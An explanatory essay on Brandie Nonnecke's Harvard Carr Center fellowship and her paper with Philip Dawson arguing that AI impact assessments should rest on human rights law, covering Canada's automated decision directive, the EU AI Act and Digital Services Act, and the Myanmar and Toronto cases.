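# Brandie Nonnecke's work on AI and human rights and her Harvard Carr Center fellowship

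## What was the fellowship, and what work is documented from it?

Brandie Nonnecke researches technology policy and internet governance and is the founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. She has also held a Technology and Human Rights Fellowship at Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Her main publication connected to Harvard is a paper with Philip Dawson on impact assessments for artificial intelligence (AI), which are structured reviews of the harm an AI system might do and how to reduce it. Nonnecke and Dawson argued that these reviews should take account of internationally recognised human rights. The Carr Center published the paper in October 2021, and the digital rights organisation Access Now published an expanded edition a year later.

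Nonnecke trained first as a designer. In a profile for the University of California, Karen Vo traces her change of field to Iowa State University, where she was building a website for a development organisation active in Uganda's Kamuli District. Most people there lacked easy access to electricity and walked a long way for clean water, yet most owned a mobile phone. This puzzled Nonnecke and led her into telecommunications policy. She completed a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2013 and moved to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, where she helped build the California Report Card (2014), an online tool with which residents graded their state government. It also showed people one another's contributions to see whether they agreed. Nonnecke told Vo that she only later recognised this as a recommender system like those of the big platforms, a realisation that led her to platform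 governance.

In late 2018 Nonnecke became the first director of the Policy Lab, a new unit of CITRIS (the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society), which spans four University of California campuses. CITRIS now calls the unit CITRIS Tech Policy, and Camille Crittenden directs it. Nonnecke is now Senior Director of Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. The Tech Policy Press page *Brandie Nonnecke* also lists her 2025 appointment to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency.

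Her interest in human rights is older than the Harvard fellowship programme, which began in 2019. A Constellation Research biography from her earlier job as a research and development manager at CITRIS describes her as researching human rights "at the intersection of law, policy, and emerging technologies". She was a 2018 RightsCon Young Leader in Human Rights in Tech, according to the World Economic Forum. RightsCon is Access Now's conference, so she had some connection with that organisation four years before it published her work.

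### The Technology and Human Rights Fellowship

The Carr Center announced its first 15 Technology and Human Rights Fellows in 2019. Mathias Risse, the Center's faculty director, expected them to do research, contribute to monthly colloquiums and take part in the Center's events on how new technologies would affect human rights in the long term. The group included academics and people from companies and campaigning organisations. Fatima Alam, a trust and safety researcher at Google, had a project on content moderation. Kate Vredenburgh, a Harvard philosopher, worked on a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Mark Latonero, of the research institute Data & Society, studied human rights as a framework for governing AI. His project was the closest to the subject that Nonnecke and Dawson, who were not in this cohort, later took up.

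The Carr Center (now the Carr-Ryan Center) started the programme partly because of the growing role of companies. The Center says that the human rights movement historically concentrated on the state and that, because of AI, it must also deal with business and technology leaders.

Later groups worked mostly online. The Carr-Ryan Center reports 10 to 15 virtual fellows a year, while an earlier Carr Center description gives the number as 9 to 12. NYSEAN circulated a call for applications, titled *Technology & Human Rights Fellowship*, with a January 2022 deadline. It offered a one-academic-year affiliation for research on the ethical and rights implications of new technology, particularly AI. The fellowship now runs from September to June and is unfunded. Nonnecke had a full-time job elsewhere, which a remote affiliation of this kind allows.

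The fellowship's theme changed to "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy" in the 2024–25 academic year. Risse now directs the fellowship with Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes an economy based on collecting personal data at enormous scale, and the Center looks for projects that connect with their writing. The first Carr Center cohort under the new theme included Pariroo Rattan, who studies how street vendors in India adopt digital biometrics and payment systems. A paper on the design of impact assessments would have fit better in the older, broader programme. The Center had become the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights by the time it announced its 2025–26 fellows.

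### Nonnecke's place in it

The Federation of American Scientists, on its page *Brandie Nonnecke*, and CENIC, on an events page with the same title, have both described Nonnecke as a current fellow and the founding director of the Policy Lab. Both biographies are undated, and neither Harvard nor CITRIS appears to have published the years of her term. Her absence from the 2019 list suggests a later cohort, but little else indicates when she served. Vo's long account of her career omits the fellowship, as do her current biographies from Tech Policy Press and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was probably a side appointment.

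*Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022) does not settle the question. The 2022 edition lists Dawson as a 2020–2021 Technology and Human Rights Fellow, but Nonnecke only as director of the CITRIS Policy Lab. Her term may not have begun yet, or she may have preferred to list her main job.

The Carr Center's publication of the first edition doesn't prove that Nonnecke was a fellow in 2021, because the Center's discussion paper series was open to outsiders who wrote with fellows. For example, Latonero signed *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021), published in the series that March, as a 2019–2020 fellow. His co-author, Aaina Agarwal, signed as a human rights lawyer and adviser to the Algorithmic Justice League, with no Harvard title.

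Even Dawson's fellowship seems to cover only part of the work. According to the footnotes, the authors consulted web pages between April 2021 and 21 October 2021, the day the first edition came out. An academic year that began in 2020 would have ended that summer. The paper is therefore a Carr Center publication by one author who had recently finished a fellowship there and another who held one at some point. No source shows that it came out of Nonnecke's own fellowship.

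In 2021, Nonnecke's Policy Lab and the organisation Taraaz ran a programme for University of California graduate students. It can be confused with Harvard's fellowship because both used the title "Technology and Human Rights Fellow". *Announcing the 2021 Technology and Human Rights Fellows* (CITRIS, 2021) names the two students chosen, Brie McLemore and Ifejesu Ogunleye. The programme had no stated connection with the Carr Center.

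### Publications and public appearances

Only one item in the table below is a Carr Center publication. The dates for her work, except those of the paper's two editions, come from Vo.

| Date | Work or appearance | Nonnecke's part | Publisher or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Meetings in Washington about a new executive order on AI | Introduced the Policy Lab to congressional representatives, with the then CITRIS director Costas Spanos | CITRIS |
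| October 2021 | Recommendations on the University of California's own use of AI | Co-chair of the working group | University of California |
| 21 October 2021 | *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* | Co-author with Dawson | Carr Center |
| October 2022 | *Human rights impact assessments for AI* | Co-author with Dawson | Access Now |
| From 2023 | *TecHype*, a video and podcast series on misunderstandings about new technology | Founder and host | CITRIS and Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy |
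| November 2023 | Briefings for the Senate Commerce Committee and members of Congress; a roundtable with the drafters of a later executive order on AI | Member of a University of California delegation | Washington |

The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Reports & Publications* also lists an amicus brief (a submission by people who are not parties to the case) that Nonnecke and other technologists filed in the US Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google*.

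In October 2021, Nonnecke and Dawson published a general paper on how organisations should assess AI. That same month, a group she co-chaired advised a very large public university on how to adopt AI safely and ethically. She was writing about governance procedures while helping to design some, and the paper's coverage of cost, staffing and timing is consistent with that.

### From discussion paper to commissioned report

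In *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Nonnecke and Dawson warned that companies and governments were adopting impact assessments for AI without agreeing on what they should cover or how to carry them out. A badly designed assessment, they argued, could perpetuate the harm it was meant to reduce. They ended with "priority considerations" for improving the assessments.

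Much of that abstract survives word for word in the 2022 edition, and the changes mostly reflect a new focus on policymakers. The new abstract names particular rules: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs automated systems in federal public services, and two laws that the European Commission had proposed, the Digital Services Act and the Artificial Intelligence Act. The "considerations" became seven recommendations for policymakers working on draft legislation. The title, which in 2021 referred to the human rights implications of algorithmic impact assessments, referred in 2022 to human rights impact assessments themselves. The new abstract also drops a phrase about "regulatory technologies", software that helps to check compliance with rules, although the body of the paper still discusses the idea.

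Access Now commissioned the 2022 edition while it was campaigning over the European proposals. The edition cites several of the group's position papers, including a joint civil society statement from November 2021, after the first edition had appeared. This is a reason to read the European recommendations as a contribution to a live political argument, but only weak evidence that Access Now dictated them, since Nonnecke and Dawson use milder wording than the group does. They write that their recommendations "could help ensure respect for human rights". Access Now, announcing the report in *Why we need human rights impact assessments for AI*, uses the word "demand" and calls it vital to make such assessments mandatory. The seven recommendations do not include a general mandate of that kind.

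### Human rights, due diligence and the two assessments

The paper relies on two United Nations documents. The older is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which lists rights that belong to every person, including privacy, free expression and a fair hearing. Under Article 2, which Nonnecke and Dawson use as an example, everyone holds these rights without discrimination. The Declaration is not a treaty, but later treaties and national laws have made many of its provisions binding. Courts and UN bodies have also spent decades interpreting the provisions in particular cases, and this body of interpretation is much of what attracted Nonnecke and Dawson to human rights as a basis for judging AI.

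Human rights law deals mainly with what states owe to people, which leaves a gap when a private company builds an AI system. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address that gap through a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy": states should protect people against abuses by businesses, companies should respect human rights in their own operations, and people who are harmed should be able to obtain redress. The principles create no new legal obligations by themselves. They matter for AI because businesses lead its development and use, as *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018), a Harvard report that predates the fellowship, pointed out.

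Under the Guiding Principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for its effects on human rights. As Nonnecke and Dawson summarise the principles, a company should assess its effects before it starts a new activity or business relationship, before major decisions such as a product launch or entry into a new market, and at intervals throughout the activity. Each time, it should work out whom the activity may affect and which human rights standards apply, then predict how the activity or a business partner could do harm and look for measures that would remove the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level.

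A human rights impact assessment (HRIA), the central review in this process, examines how an organisation's strategy, practice or product affects, or could affect, people's internationally recognised human rights. Nonnecke and Dawson take this definition from Latonero and Agarwal. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of an algorithmic system's possible harms and the steps to reduce them, though Nonnecke and Dawson acknowledge that the term has no settled meaning. Some versions include human rights, while others cover only matters such as health, safety and ethics.

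A case that Access Now cites illustrates the difference. Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to detect benefits fraud and falsely accused and penalised thousands of people, many of them from minorities or on low incomes. An algorithmic impact assessment of such a system might well begin with the training data and the software's error rates for different groups. A human rights impact assessment would begin with the people who could be accused, and ask which of their rights a false accusation would violate and how they could contest it.

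## Why did Nonnecke and Dawson want human rights in AI impact assessments?

Organisations that review an AI system need a standard to judge it by, and by 2021 they had many to choose from. Nonnecke and Dawson cite an inventory of at least 170 sets of AI principles, frameworks and guidelines. Most listed similar values, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, but universities, campaign groups and governments had written these documents with different priorities and ethical theories in mind. Two organisations could therefore both promise "fairness" and mean quite different things by it.

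Nonnecke and Dawson favoured human rights law because it has a long record of interpretation. They quote the scholars Alessandro Mantelero and Samantha Esposito, who call human rights norms "clearer, better defined" than AI principles. Their main example is non-discrimination. Someone reviewing a hiring tool can check it against how the law has treated discrimination in employment, instead of inventing a definition. Latonero and Agarwal similarly say that a statistical test can reveal that a system treats two groups differently, and that human rights law helps to determine when the difference is unlawful.

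The argument also implies that transparency can be a legal duty. A person who loses a benefit cannot challenge the decision if they don't know that software was involved, or if nobody can explain the result. Administrative law generally entitles people to reasons for a decision against them and a chance to contest it. A government system that cannot provide reasons may therefore breach existing law, whether or not its designers value explainability.

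Nonnecke and Dawson add that many influential bodies already endorse human rights for AI, including the engineering association IEEE and the 42 countries that have pledged to uphold the OECD's AI principles. This support is weaker than it looks, because those endorsements are themselves AI principles, and an organisation can promise to respect human rights just as vaguely as it promises fairness. The argument for using human rights has to rest on the case law and regulation that back them.

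### How settled are the rights?

When two rights conflict, human rights provide a less settled standard than Nonnecke and Dawson's argument requires. Removing a post from a platform limits someone's expression, but leaving it up may endanger the people it targets. Nonnecke and Dawson offer no rule for resolving such conflicts. The law allows limits on privacy, expression and assembly, and courts typically ask whether a limit serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The answer depends on the facts, so an assessor has a method and some precedents, but the precedents may not be close if the technology is new. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, at the University of Amsterdam, treat trade-offs between rights as the crux of the AI debate and examine whether an assessment built on a commonly accepted core of human rights can handle them.

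Even non-discrimination is hard to assess. Software can sort people by combinations of traits that no law protects, even when no programmer intends it. Latonero and Agarwal suggest that policymakers may have to redefine the scope of non-discrimination norms to deal with this. If so, assessors can't rely on existing law to define discrimination in these cases.

It can also be hard to determine what a company should do about a harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, that depends on whether the company caused the harm, contributed to it or was directly linked to it through a business relationship, and experts can disagree sharply about which applies. A review that Facebook commissioned found that it had neither caused nor contributed to human rights harms in Myanmar. John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, argued in November 2018 that when a company persistently refuses to make substantial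 changes, the finding that it contributed to the harm becomes "inescapable".

I think a more modest version of the argument holds. Human rights law gives assessors a list of questions that the company did not write, and past answers to argue from. That is an advantage over a company's own principles, though it won't settle the hard cases.

### The two assessments compared

Algorithmic impact assessments vary in content, so the comparison below is between typical forms.

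| | Algorithmic impact assessment | Human rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system and its training data | An organisation's strategy, practice or product, and the place where it operates |
| Scope | Usually bias, explainability and other risks that are easy to foresee and measure | Any internationally recognised right, with attention to local legal protections, past abuses and business partners |
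| Timing | Ideally during early design, but often a single review | Before a new activity, at major decisions and at intervals afterwards |
| Assessor | Mostly the developer or the public body that will use the system | The company or a consultant it hires, who should consult affected people |
| Publication | Varies; compulsory for Canadian federal departments | Usually the company's choice |

The most important difference between the two kinds of assessment is what they examine, as the Dutch benefits case illustrated. A software review tends to reveal problems that changing the software can fix, while a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) may show that a product is acceptable in one country and dangerous in another. Nonnecke and Dawson want to combine the two, using the technical review to identify what the system does and human rights law to help trace how that affects people.

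Take, for example, a face-matching system, with figures invented for illustration. Suppose police use it to compare everyone entering a large public gathering with a watch list, and it has a false-match rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a thousand people who are not on the list. If it checks 50,000 such people once each, it will wrongly flag about 50 of them. If ten people on the list also attend and the system catches them all, about five out of six alerts will still be wrong.

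A technical assessment would record the false-match rate, how often the system misses people on the list, and the similarity score that triggers an alert. A good one would also break the errors down by group. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 people belong to one minority and have a false-match rate of 0.5%. That tenth of the crowd would account for about 25 of the 50 false alerts, even though the overall rate stayed at 0.1%. Such a gap is realistic. Latonero and Agarwal cite 2018 research that found commercial software for classifying gender from faces performed much worse on darker-skinned women.

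In an HRIA, the assessor would first ask what happens to the 50 people, since being detained overnight is much worse than being asked a question and waved through. The assessor would also ask whether others now avoid protests, the "chilling effect" that Nonnecke and Dawson give as an example of a harm that technical reviews overlook. People who stay at home never pass the camera, so they don't appear in any error rate. The assessor would then check whether a person wrongly stopped would learn that software was responsible, and whether they could complain and have the record deleted. Better accuracy would reduce wrongful stops, but it might not make people more willing to attend protests, since those who fear being identified have more reason to stay away if the system works.

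### How an assessment can fail

Nonnecke and Dawson feared that assessments would become "smokescreens" for abuse. Most guidance reserves assessment for high-risk systems, so a developer who chooses its own system's risk label has an incentive to choose a low one and avoid scrutiny. The developer will often run the review as well, because it knows the system best, and this gives it a large say in what counts as a harm. If it looks only at the software's measurable properties, it may wrongly believe it has done its due diligence. A single review may also become outdated, because new data, new users or an update can change the risks.

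Fixing all this costs money. Some companies set up a central AI governance unit, which means hiring specialists and training design, development and deployment teams that have quite different skills. Smaller companies may hire consultants, or reserve in-depth reviews for the applications they believe are riskiest. Mantelero and Esposito think a full HRIA with fieldwork and local consultation is probably too expensive for small projects. Nonnecke and Dawson follow them and suggest "light touch" versions that match the context, the risk and the stage of development. This is sensible, but somebody must still decide which projects get the light version, which raises the labelling problem again.

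### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known failed HRIA had several of the features that reformers usually ask for. In 2018, UN investigators reported that Myanmar's government had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. They described how officials and prominent monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook commissioned an HRIA from an outside non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, which consulted people in Myanmar and applied the Guiding Principles. Facebook published the full assessment.

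Latonero and Agarwal found two central omissions in the review. It did not discuss News Feed, the algorithm that decides which posts people see and favours those likely to hold their attention. It also did not examine the decades of state persecution of the Rohingya, where they think any HRIA in Myanmar should begin. The review emphasised the country's social and political conditions and recommended measures such as digital literacy work. Facebook responded with a separate policy on content moderation and human rights and more Burmese-speaking reviewers, but did not change the algorithm or the business model.

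The review also came too late, after the killings. Latonero and Agarwal argue that Facebook should have made a baseline assessment, a study of existing human rights conditions, before it entered the market. Myanmar was just emerging from military rule, and mobile access jumped to 56% by 2015 in a country where only 1% of people had recently used the internet. A baseline study would surely have identified the danger, but Facebook might not have acted on it. Local activists travelled to its California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to warn the company, and it largely ignored them.

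Myanmar therefore only partly supports Nonnecke and Dawson's position. A technical assessment of News Feed would have covered part of what the human rights review missed, which supports their case for combining the two. But the review fell short even though it used outside reviewers, included local consultation and was published in full.

### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Nonnecke and Dawson offer Toronto as a possible example of better timing. Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company Alphabet, planned a smart city district there. Assessors carried out an HRIA before the project had final confirmation. They examined more than 50 proposed digital technologies, some of which might have used AI, and consulted specialists and local groups extensively.

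The project was abandoned, and the final report of the HRIA was never published. Nonnecke and Dawson write that the exercise accelerated and improved the human rights work already under way, citing an affidavit from a lawsuit over the development. They do not claim that the assessment led to the cancellation. Without the report, outsiders cannot compare its findings with the plans or see which technologies, if any, the assessment changed. The Toronto project shows that a company can arrange a broad assessment early, but it is poor evidence that such an assessment works.

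### Can an HRIA become a cover for harm?

Latonero and Agarwal ask whether HRIAs will turn into "ethics washing", in which a company pretends to care so that it can avoid changing anything. ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021) introduces a paper that calls the same worry "human rights washing". The objection is serious because the authority of human rights law, the method's main attraction, would also make it very effective at hiding a company's inaction.

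Nonnecke and Dawson argue that companies should begin reviews at the design stage, repeat them at critical points, match them to the risk and involve independent human rights experts, civil society and affected groups. They also think a review should be able to end a project if no adequate safeguard exists. Given what happened in Myanmar, I find repeated reviews and the power to end a project more convincing than the call for outsiders, because an expert can only make recommendations and the company still decides what to do.

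Latonero and Agarwal go further in suggesting that civil society groups could run their own HRIAs without a company's consent. These groups would avoid the conflict of interest, but they would need funding, and companies often cite trade secrecy to refuse access to their systems.

The methods were still provisional during this debate. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* was a first version that drew on a November 2019 workshop with 20 expert reviewers. The Council of Europe (2021) proposed a possible methodology and left a concrete model for later. For AI, Latonero and Agarwal recommended teams of human rights specialists, computer scientists and social scientists. These teams would record conditions before launch, choose indicators to track, test for harm to subgroups and read the developers' documentation of their design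 choices. A finding that an algorithm contributed to a harm is enough to call for action, so the teams would not have to prove that it caused the harm, which is often close to impossible.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada built some of these concerns into a mandatory procedure for government. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers software that makes, or helps officials make, administrative decisions on matters such as benefits and entry to the country. Nonnecke and Dawson say that it came into force in May 2020, but the directive's text gives April 2019 as the effective date and April 2020 as the deadline for compliance.

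Early enforcement was weak. Nonnecke and Dawson found in September 2021 that departments had completed and published few assessments, and they cite a newspaper report in which the privacy commissioner said National Defence had skirted the rules. They attribute some of this to the ordinary difficulty of finding staff, expertise and institutional support for a new compliance tool.

The procedure is now more elaborate. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for those measures, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in Level I (up to 25%), Level II (up to 50%), Level III (up to 75%) or Level IV (above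 75%).

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a Level II system can decide alone. A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. With enough credit for mitigation, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. The department has then used its own answers to avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker, perhaps for good reasons.

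Two other features of the scoring bear on Nonnecke and Dawson's fears. Questions about effects on people, including their rights, equality and dignity, carry 52 of the 169 risk points, slightly fewer than questions about data. A system that scored the maximum on those questions and zero on the rest would reach only 31%, or Level II. This extreme case shows how a points system can understate a grave harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the system look safer. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warned more generally that people can misread such scores, especially where documentation and guidance are lacking.

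The directive's coverage is broad but has large gaps. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, it covers about 97 institutions. The rules apply even when an official makes the final decision, and they cover facial recognition that flags people for extra scrutiny, similar to the system in the illustration. They exclude the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, though the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can for national security systems.

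Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a blog post by a company that sells digital services to governments, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems that predate 24 June 2025 to comply as well. Button also reports that the government's own reviews have criticised the lack of independent enforcement and the fact that departments score themselves. Nonnecke and Dawson had identified both weaknesses in self-assessment five years earlier.

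It is hard to tell whether the assessments change what departments do. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) points to immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as signs of what happens without human judgment, but failures alone cannot show what an assessment prevented. The best evidence would be a comparison of the questionnaires that departments complete at the start of design and again before launch. Departments have to publish only the final version, however, so the public cannot see what changed.

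## What did the paper ask of lawmakers and standards bodies, and what happened?

Nonnecke and Dawson addressed their seven recommendations to policymakers in general, but most respond to problems they saw in two European proposals that have since become law. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. The table paraphrases each recommendation and compares it with the rules and standards in late 2026. Other organisations wanted similar measures during the negotiations, so a close match does not show that the paper influenced the result.

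| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large platforms should assess risks to human rights and disclose what they do about them | The Digital Services Act requires both | Close, but the draft already required most of this |
| 2. Standards for managing AI quality and risk should explicitly address human rights | A new European risk management standard covers fundamental rights; the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is less explicit | Partial |
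| 3. Independent assessors and auditors should include people with human rights expertise | Neither Act explicitly requires this | Poor |
| 4. Problems found after launch should trigger independent checks, and affected people should be able to prompt investigations | Companies must report serious incidents and people can complain, but no independent assessment follows automatically | Partial |
| 5. Everyone with a stake should help develop a model method for assessing human rights risks | The Council of Europe has a voluntary method | Fairly close |
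| 6. Governments should help human rights experts and civil society take part in writing standards | The AI Act calls for broad participation but provides no money for it | Partial |
| 7. Research funding and pilot schemes should together speed up tools for privacy, bias detection and monitoring, and help adapt certification to different settings | Every EU country must have a supervised AI testing scheme by August 2027 | Loose |

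### Self-assessment in the AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft would ban a few uses, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques, and apply most of its requirements to high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Independent bodies would assess certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Most other providers could assess their own systems.

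Nonnecke and Dawson worried about how self-assessment would work alongside harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A product that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching EU rules, so a company could check its own work against the standard and benefit from that presumption. If the standard neglected human rights, the company's assessment probably would too. They cited legal scholars who feared this would happen because human rights experts and civil society groups faced barriers to joining the committees that write standards.

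The final Act keeps most of this arrangement. Under Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers in seven of the eight high-risk areas in the Act's Annex III assess themselves, without an independent body. Those areas include education, employment, welfare and policing. In the eighth, biometrics, providers can also assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards, according to the German technology association VDE. The Commission can extend independent assessment to other areas, but only for systems that do not follow harmonised standards or similar EU specifications.

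A provider may also conclude that its system, though used in a listed area, poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, has called for a narrow reading of this exemption to prevent loopholes. Nonnecke and Dawson had the same fear about developers choosing their own risk label. Providers that use the exemption must still document their reasoning and register the system.

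Nonnecke and Dawson wanted an independent assessment when a provider failed to monitor its system after launch or reported a serious incident, and suggested that the system might have to leave the market until it passed. The final rules are weaker. The AI Act counts breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When a provider reports such a breach, the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. People who suspect a violation can also complain to the authority. It can investigate, but an incident does not automatically lead to an independent conformity assessment. A substantial modification to the system does require a new assessment, which most providers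 carry out themselves.

### Human rights in risk management

Nonnecke and Dawson also asked lawmakers to name human rights risks in Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They hoped this would encourage standards writers to cover human rights too. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Fundamental rights is the EU's term for the rights in its own Charter, which overlap heavily with international human rights. Of the paper's specific drafting requests, this one matches the law most closely.

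Another paragraph of Article 9 narrows the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. In the earlier police face-matching example, the provider would have to address a higher false-match rate for a minority, because better training data might lower it. The provider could argue that it need not consider people who avoid protests for fear of being identified, since no change to the software would reassure them. Such harms are left largely to the organisation that uses the system.

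### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act calls that organisation the deployer. Article 27, which had no equivalent in the Commission's draft, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy, *Article 27*, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must also identify the people and groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they risk, and explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment if circumstances change.

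The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to do the assessment, even though hiring is a high-risk use. Article 27 is therefore much narrower than a general requirement for HRIAs.

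Nobody has to comply with it yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include all those that Article 27 covers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already come under other EU safety laws. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

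Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without assessing its effects on fundamental rights.

### The limits of data protection impact assessments

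Many European organisations already carry out data protection impact assessments, which are similar. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires them before high-risk processing of personal data. Some regulators and campaigners had proposed using these assessments to meet the AI Act's requirements too. Nonnecke and Dawson thought they could help but identified three limits.

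The assessment is mainly for systems that use personal data. Nonnecke and Dawson's example of what it could miss was AI that controls critical infrastructure, whose failure could be catastrophic for people even if it held no information about them. Article 27 fixes the general problem by applying whether or not a system uses personal data, but it exempts critical infrastructure, the case they used as their example.

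Data protection impact assessments also focus on individuals, so they may overlook collective rights, such as the right to a cultural identity, and harm to society or the environment. Article 27 refers to groups as well as individuals. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to interpret this broadly enough to include risks to democracy. It gives the example of social media algorithms that favour extreme views. Individual users may not notice any harm, but the cumulative effect on elections could be severe.

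Human rights may not capture such effects well either. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Richard Ringfield raised this doubt on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum. Ringfield, who works for Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, thought many of AI's biggest effects would be on society rather than on individuals. Jhalak Kakkar, of the Centre for Communication Governance in India, replied that lawyers are already extending rights such as privacy to groups. That helps with harm to an identifiable community, but less with an effect as diffuse as a change in how a country educates its children.

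The third limit is that practice varies across the EU and there is no strict duty to publish assessments. The AI Act should make practice more consistent, because deployers will use a common template. The European Commission has said it was preparing that template, along with guidelines. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration, but Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the full assessment. ENNHRI recommends putting the findings in public registers, since people who cannot see them may be unable to tell whether a system has harmed them or to seek redress.

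### Should the assessment be compulsory?

Access Now wanted mandatory HRIAs. Digital Watch reports that the forum's panellists, who included representatives of Google and the telecoms company Telenor, broadly agreed that HRIAs should be compulsory for high-risk AI. The main argument is that voluntary assessment depends on a company's goodwill, and the companies most likely to cause harm may be the least willing to look for it.

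The usual objection is that companies already face too many overlapping assessments. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because it had found the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". It also changed Article 27, under which the fundamental rights assessment was originally meant to complement the data protection one. A deployer can now cite or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment where they already meet an Article 27 requirement.

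This reasonably avoids duplication, such as a welfare office having to describe the same software twice. But the data protection document contains answers only to the questions its writers considered. ENNHRI had warned in 2025 that organisations might save money by giving the whole task to their data protection officers, who may know little about rights other than privacy. Article 27 does not require the assessor to have human rights expertise, so the new wording makes that shortcut more tempting.

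Kakkar suggested that companies may be franker about problems if finding one does not automatically bring a penalty. This is a good argument against punishing companies for what they discover, but a law could still require the assessment and penalize only those that skip it or ignore the results.

### Platforms and their auditors

The Digital Services Act needed fewer changes. Under the Commission's draft, very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, already had to assess "systemic risks" to fundamental rights each year. Nonnecke and Dawson thought this combined features of both types of impact assessment, and they preferred its public reporting to the secrecy of data protection impact assessments. They wanted platforms to make the yearly assessment part of continuing human rights due diligence and to consult independent experts, civil society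 and other stakeholders. They also wanted the outside auditors who check compliance to have human rights expertise.

The expanded edition came too late to influence the EU's Digital Services Act. Negotiators agreed on the Act's content in spring 2022, and the EU adopted it that October, the month Access Now published the paper. Nonnecke and Dawson still describe the user threshold as under negotiation. Any influence on the Act would have had to come from the 2021 edition or from direct contact with lawmakers.

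The final Act satisfies some of these requests. Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which resembles the repeated assessments Nonnecke and Dawson favoured. The Act mentions consultation with affected groups, independent experts and civil society only in its preamble, as something platforms should do where appropriate. Article 37 keeps the draft's emphasis on auditors' risk management and technical competence and does not mention human rights. An auditor who does not know how courts weigh free expression against other rights can therefore still judge how well a platform has assessed threats to it.

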